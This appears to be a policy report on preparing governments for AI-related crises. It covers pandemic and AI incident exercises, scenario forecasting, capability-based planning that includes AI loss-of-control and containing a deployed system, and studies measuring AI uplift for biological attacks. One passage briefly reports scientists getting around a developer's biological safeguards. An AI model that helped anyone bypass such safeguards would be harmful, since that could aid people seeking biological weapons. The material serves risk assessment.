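The UK's 2025 national exercise, Pegasus, was its largest ever for a pandemic. According to the Cabinet Office, it had three core days and involved the UK and devolved governments, public agencies, local emergency planners, businesses, charities and academics. Officials used it to try out a tool that estimates how many people a disaster would hit especially hard.

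The first findings fed into a pandemic strategy that the government published in March 2026, with improvements planned up to 2030. The Cabinet Office aimed to complete a full report in winter 2026, more than a year after the exercise. Until the government publishes a list of the gaps, outsiders can't check whether it has closed them. No pandemic has tested the changes since, and the largest international outbreak the government reports handling was one of hantavirus on a cruise ship in May 2026, in which it evacuated just over 20 British nationals.

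### An exercise for AI incidents

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has published the results of two government exercises on AI. In June 2024, more than 50 specialists from government and industry discussed how they would respond to an attack on an AI system. In September, about 150 people took part in a second exercise about an incident in the financial sector. CISA used the lessons to write its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, released in January 2025.

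The playbook explains what a company should report after an attack on its AI system, whom it should tell and what CISA will do with the information. A security team could use these instructions the same day. But reporting is voluntary, so the playbook can't help with a company that prefers to keep an incident quiet. It also doesn't record what participants got wrong, so a later exercise could not easily measure improvement. CISA could fix this by publishing results such as how long participants took to identify the affected system and how many knew whom to call.

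### Turning a scenario into questions

Scenarios cover large questions that matter to governments but are too vague to score. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology tried to turn them into forecasting questions in the pilot of its Foretell platform. Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* describes three scenarios for AI and US-China relations: the two countries keep a tense balance, tensions ease as the AI industry grows worldwide, or globalisation breaks down and AI becomes more national.

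The centre identified shorter-term signs of each future and matched them with measurable quantities, such as trade between the two countries and the size of the US Defense Department's AI grants. Foretell's 1,000 members then forecast these quantities. Early results pointed towards futures with rising tension and more military spending on AI research.

The same approach works for Open Frontier, one of the Government Office for Science's 2026 scenarios. In this scenario, freely downloadable ("open-weight") models almost catch up with the best proprietary ones, the leading developers lose value in 2028, and attackers mostly outpace defenders. The table turns these claims into three questions that would all resolve by the end of 2028, with invented probabilities.

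| Question | Chance of "yes" if Open Frontier is happening | Chance of "yes" if not | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the research group Epoch AI estimate that open-weight models are less than two months behind the best proprietary ones? | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| Will OpenAI or Anthropic be worth at least 40% less than at its earlier peak? | 60% | 30% | 2 |
| Will the UK's National Cyber Security Centre report at least twice as many nationally significant incidents in its 2028 review as in its 2026 one? | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |

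The first question is the most informative, because a "yes" would be four times as likely in Open Frontier as in other futures. The gap between models was about three months when the office wrote its scenarios. The third question is weak because cyberattacks could double in many futures. If the answers were otherwise independent, three "yes" answers would be 12 times as likely in Open Frontier as in other futures (4 × 2 × 1.5). The real figure would be lower because the answers are probably linked, since a smaller gap between models could itself reduce the value of the leading companies.

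Forecasters can answer these questions without giving a probability to Open Frontier itself. This helps because the office's scenarios overlap, so their probabilities would not have to add up to 100%. A ministry could also tie a decision to a forecast. For example, if forecasters put the first question above 50%, the science department could begin drafting rules for people who modify open-weight models.

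### Planning for capabilities instead of predictions

Another approach is to ask what a government would need to be able to do in many different crises. Defence planners have used this method for decades, and Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) apply it to AI in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. They consider four kinds of crisis: loss of control, a dangerous concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each, they choose three yes-or-no features, such as whether somebody intended the harm, and look for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. This keeps them from collecting many versions of one story. American planners made that mistake in the 2000s, when 12 of their 15 national scenarios involved terrorism.

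The team lists 65 things a government might need to do, such as contain an AI system that is already in use. For each capability and scenario, assessors answer three questions:

- Does the crisis call for this capability?
- Could a competent government improvise it in time?
- Would the response fail without it?

They then rate the capability's effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3. Officials can apply different rules to the same ratings. A "no-regret" rule counts the scenarios in which the capability is at least moderately effective without severe side effects. A "decisive" rule counts only those in which it would change the course of the crisis.

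The choice of rule can matter a great deal. Coordinating institutions ranked near the top under most rules but was decisive in only 4% of scenarios. Containing a deployed system was decisive in 32%, the highest share of any capability. A government that used only the no-regret rule might therefore build a very good coordination centre but be unable to shut down a deployed system.

These results are only a demonstration. The team itself rated 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. A full study of all 65 across 28 scenarios would require several experts to judge each of 1,820 pairs. The choice of scenarios also affects the result, because a capability that helps mainly in cyberattacks will score higher if the library contains more cyberattack scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge this and give every scenario equal weight, which avoids forecasting but treats an unlikely danger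 like a probable one.

In the early results, the assessors judged that a government would usually have to prepare 12 of the 13 capabilities in advance. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 were also indispensable, so a government with 11 of them might still fail. As inexpensive first steps, Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis and checking which contacts with AI companies and foreign regulators already exist.

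The UK has a process that could take on this work. Its National Capabilities Assessment covers 23 kinds of emergency response, and in 2026 the Cabinet Office had a dedicated red team challenge it for the first time. But the assessment tests these responses against planning assumptions drawn from reasonable worst cases, and Mengesha and colleagues found no body responsible for working out what an AI crisis would require across departments. Their method also lacks a way to decide when to fund a capability. Forecasting questions could help. For instance, a ministry could fund a shutdown team once forecasters expect AI agents to pass a stated level of autonomy within two years.

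## What different methods found about AI and biological weapons

Since 2023, governments have been asking whether AI makes biological attacks more likely. That year, a US presidential order told developers of the most advanced AI to test whether their systems could help people produce biological weapons. Researchers have since studied the question with red teams, knowledge tests, a laboratory trial and surveys of forecasters, and their results seem to conflict. In 2025 an AI model beat virologists on a difficult test, but novices who used it and similar models that summer were no more likely to complete a series of laboratory tasks than novices who had only the internet.

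### Attack plans with and without AI

In 2023 RAND tested whether AI helped people plan a biological attack. It funded the study from donations and its own income, with no government client. Mouton, Lucas and Guest published the results in January 2024 in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*.

Forty-five researchers from RAND and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific formed 15 teams of three. Each team played a group of attackers, such as a doomsday cult, and had seven weeks to write a plan, with up to 80 hours of work per person. The main comparison involved 12 teams, three for each of four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had a language model, either A or B. The report doesn't name the models.

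Four biology experts and four security experts scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They first scored each plan individually, then discussed it in person and scored it again. A plan's viability was the square root of the product of its biology and security scores. This penalises a plan that is strong in only one respect. For example, scores of 5 and 1 give 2.2, while two scores of 3 give 3.

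| Teams | Average viability |
|---|---|
| Internet only | 3.52 |
| Internet and model A | 3.64 |
| Internet and model B | 2.96 |

The teams with AI scored 0.22 points lower on average. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time. None of the 15 plans was good enough to carry out.

With so few teams, the exercise could reliably detect only a difference of about one point. Mouton and colleagues calculate that it would take ten times as many teams to detect a difference of 0.22. The members' skills seemed to matter more than access to AI. Three extra teams, all with AI, tested this. Two teams with little knowledge of biology or AI scored 1.25 and 2.12. A team of AI specialists scored 5.24, the highest in the study, but mainly because its members read the scientific literature carefully. (Only four experts scored its plan, and they skipped the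 discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.)

Model A also refused many requests, so its users went back to searching the internet. The study therefore tested 2023 models with their safeguards on, and it covered planning but not laboratory work. The report acknowledges that its results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". The public announcement was less careful, and Walsh (2024) quotes it as concluding that chatbots add nothing to the danger of such an attack by terrorists or other non-state groups.

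AI developers have run similar tests on their own models. In January 2024 OpenAI reported a study of 50 biology experts and 50 students. Experts with access to GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale than experts without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but both differences could have been due to chance. By 2026 the effect was clearer. In an Anthropic trial with 33 doctoral-level biologists, those with AI averaged 0.64 on a planning task and those with only the internet averaged 0.37. None of the plans was fully workable.

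In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also published by RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) reach the opposite conclusion to RAND's 2024 study. They argue from examples that models can already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon. The two publications cover different generations of AI and use different kinds of evidence. Examples can show that a model gives useful guidance, but measuring how much more a user learns from it than from a search engine requires a comparison group.

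### Tests of knowledge

The Virology Capabilities Test, which the non-profits SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety released in 2025, measures knowledge of how to fix problems in laboratory procedures. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts on the same questions. The experts' score was low partly because a question can have several right answers and a partly correct selection earns no marks.

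Later models have stayed well ahead of the experts, and developers have begun testing other skills. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes two newer tests of OpenAI's model. One, designed by OpenAI, has the model predict whether unpublished experiments will support a hypothesis. The other, by Sequitur Research, measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out alone.

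Scale Labs, SecureBio and researchers at Oxford and Berkeley tested whether novices could use a model's knowledge, which the model's own score doesn't show. They gave novices several sets of biology questions to answer on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The share of correct answers was about three and a half times as high with AI. The paper's figure of "4.16 times more accurate" is a ratio of odds.

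AI did not help on every set of questions. On one set that required long written answers about virology, novices with AI scored 0.53 and novices without it scored 0.58, a difference that could be due to chance.

### The laboratory trial

A novice who can answer questions may still be unable to do the work by hand. Active Site, a research non-profit, tested this in a randomised trial between June and August 2025. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* lists the funders as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI developers, and two philanthropic organisations, Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation. The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the trial's advisory board. The researchers consulted the funders on the design but gave them no control over it.

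*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet only. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that used low-risk materials and together resembled the process of making a virus. Participants received safety training and a four-hour introduction to AI, but no instructions for the tasks. The models' biological safeguards were off. The scientists who assessed the work did not know which group it came from.

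The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This is weak evidence that AI made no difference, because so few people succeeded. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. With a success rate of only 6.6% without AI, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

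Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat:

- The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without.
- The AI group succeeded at that task about six days sooner.
- A larger share of the AI group completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.
- A statistical model that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

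The gap in growing cells was just short of statistical significance. It was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions, but excluding dropouts makes that comparison less reliable. The researchers also chose the pooled model after seeing how few people had succeeded. Together, the results make a modest benefit more likely than none and a very large one unlikely.

People who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by watching and practising. A later analysis by SecureBio and RAND found that bad advice also contributed.

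Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, studied one task that began with a choice participants could make entirely on a computer. According to the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who reached this choice made it correctly. When Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks, they found that only 29 had used a combination and method that could work. Twelve people completed the task, so the success rate for the practical part could be as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56). The 29 may have been more capable than the rest, so the others might not have done as well even with better advice. But the AI models of 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes the researchers found, which is a good reason to expect a larger effect in a new trial.

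The other laboratory evidence is limited. A pilot at the US government's Los Alamos National Laboratory compared employees with and without AI and found no clear difference, but it had only ten participants. Active Site plans to repeat its own trial as AI improves.

One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), recommends running such trials about every six months. The first cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and developers released four leading models during it. A government that relied only on trials would therefore always be assessing outdated models. Knowledge tests are quicker, and governments can use the trials to judge how far to trust those tests.

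### What forecasters expected

For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters how AI's abilities might affect the risk of an epidemic. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

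Most participants thought AI would not do this until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio found that o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

If the experts had been right about the effect of this ability, passing the threshold should have raised their estimates a lot. Suppose c is the chance that AI passes it in time, and r is the risk if it doesn't. Then the overall risk is

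0.3% = c × 1.5% + (1 − c) × r

Even if r were zero, c could be at most 20%. Once AI had passed the threshold, c was 100% and the estimate should have been 1.5%. (The calculation is exact only for one person's answers, because medians need not add up in this way.)

The institute's next survey found no such rise. Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists at Active Site's request, before any of them knew the trial's results (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median risk for 2028 was again 0.3%, although the new question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The two surveys questioned different people, so the lower estimate doesn't necessarily mean that anyone changed their mind. The earlier experts may have imagined that an AI able to pass the test would be much more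 useful to an attacker than o3 turned out to be. A government that had taken emergency measures because of the 1.5% estimate would have acted on a figure that a later panel did not support.

Respondents to the same survey forecast what share of novices would complete the three core tasks. The last column below shows each group's median forecast for novices with AI divided by its median forecast for novices without it.

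| | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

All these forecasts were too high, the virologists' most of all. Even the superforecasters' 16% was much too high, since at a true rate of 16%, four or fewer of 77 people would succeed less than 1% of the time. The differences between the groups are less certain because the groups were small.

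The trial gives less reason to doubt the forecasters' views of how much AI helps, since all three forecast ratios lie inside its interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The virologists' forecasts of the success rates were the least accurate, but their ratio was closest to both the trial result and the pooled estimate of 1.42. They seem to have misjudged novices' ability more than AI's effect, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner.

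Forecasters expected AI to take years longer than it did to match experts on a test, in line with other forecasts that underestimated AI progress. They also expected novices with AI to achieve far more in the laboratory than the novices did. Because these errors are in opposite directions, a government can't correct both by making every forecast about AI more alarming or every forecast less alarming.

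After learning the trial's results, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the epidemic risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, a small change given that the middle half of the original answers ran from 0.005% to 1%. That range narrowed considerably in the second round, perhaps partly because the forecasters had also seen each other's answers.

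As with other rare events, the outcome will reveal little about which estimate was better. The forecasts for a repeat of the trial will be easier to check. The median forecaster expected 7% of novices with AI to complete the core tasks in 2026 and 11% in 2030. These forecasts may prove too low, because the forecasters made them before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how much bad advice had held novices back.

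### Why the results differ

The studies measured different things. A knowledge test measures what an AI model can answer, a planning exercise measures how good a written plan is, and a laboratory trial measures which laboratory tasks people can carry out. The chance of an epidemic depends on all of these, and on how many people try to cause one and what happens after they succeed in the laboratory.

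In an invented example, there is a 10% chance each year that a group of novices attempts an attack. The group has a 50% chance of making a workable plan, a 6% chance of succeeding in the laboratory and a 10% chance of then causing an epidemic. Multiplying these four probabilities gives a 0.03% yearly risk of an epidemic.

| Change due to AI | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.030% |
| Laboratory success rises 1.42 times | 0.043% |
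| An attempt becomes twice as likely | 0.060% |
| Both | 0.085% |

If novices could not act on an AI model's advice, the model could double its score on a knowledge test without changing any of the four numbers. AI could also raise the risk without making anyone more skilled, by persuading more people that an attack was worth trying.

None of these studies measured the number of attempts, and biological attacks have been too rare for the historical record to help much. Mouton and colleagues cite a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over about 50 years, of which 36, or about one in 5,800, used a biological weapon. (Their report gives this share as 0.0001%, but it is about 0.02%.) At least half of those 36 attacks killed nobody.

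AI developers' records of misuse could supply some of the missing evidence. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* describes a report that Anthropic published in September 2026 about working scientists who had got around its biological safeguards. Anthropic did not claim that they meant any harm. Such records can show how often people get past the safeguards, but a developer often can't tell why.

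Novices are also only part of the danger. The forecasters' answers give a rough idea of how large a part they thought it was. Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a new trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI, instead of about 5%. The median risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, or 2.3 times. Suppose a share s of the risk rises in proportion to novices' success and the rest stays the same. Then

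(1 − s) + 5s = 2.3

and s is about one third. In another question, 50% of novices succeeded and the risk rose to 1.3%, which gives almost the same share. The forecasters thus answered as if about two-thirds of the risk had nothing to do with how well novices do in a laboratory. Much of it may come from trained scientists or from accidents, since the question covered any human-caused outbreak and not only attacks.

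The Active Site trial can't show how much AI helps trained scientists. Anthropic's planning results suggest that it helps them, but a laboratory trial with experts would be harder to run because fewer people are available to recruit and success is harder to define when the work is new.

### What official assessments concluded

Official bodies have been more willing to describe AI's abilities than to estimate the chance of an attack. The main US study is the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), which the Defense Department, the Army Research Office and the National Academy of Sciences funded. It focuses on specialised AI tools that learn from biological data, such as programs that predict protein shapes. It therefore deals more with whether AI could help someone design a more dangerous agent than with whether a chatbot could help a novice make a known one.

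The committee found that these tools still had a limited ability to predict how a pathogen causes disease, partly because they depend on data from laboratory experiments. The committee also expected AI to help defenders. The National Academies' announcement, *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* (Fuller, 2025), presents monitoring and safeguards as necessary alongside the use of AI to develop medical countermeasures. The report came out in March 2025, a month before the finding that o3 could match top virologists. The two findings are compatible because answering questions about laboratory procedures is a different skill from predicting how a new pathogen would behave.

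The evidence as of late 2026 suggests that AI gives novices far better answers, probably gives them modest practical help, and may help experts more. No study supports a precise figure for how much AI raises the chance of an attack. The forecasts about safeguards are more useful for deciding what to do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, experts put the yearly risk of an epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented jailbreaks and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

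For an epidemic with at least 100,000 deaths, that reduction would prevent at least 850 expected deaths a year. The figure is based on experts' guesses about a situation that has not arisen, and the laboratory trial suggests that AI was far from creating it in 2025. But because safeguards take months to build, the METR post advises developers to have them ready before a trial shows they are needed.
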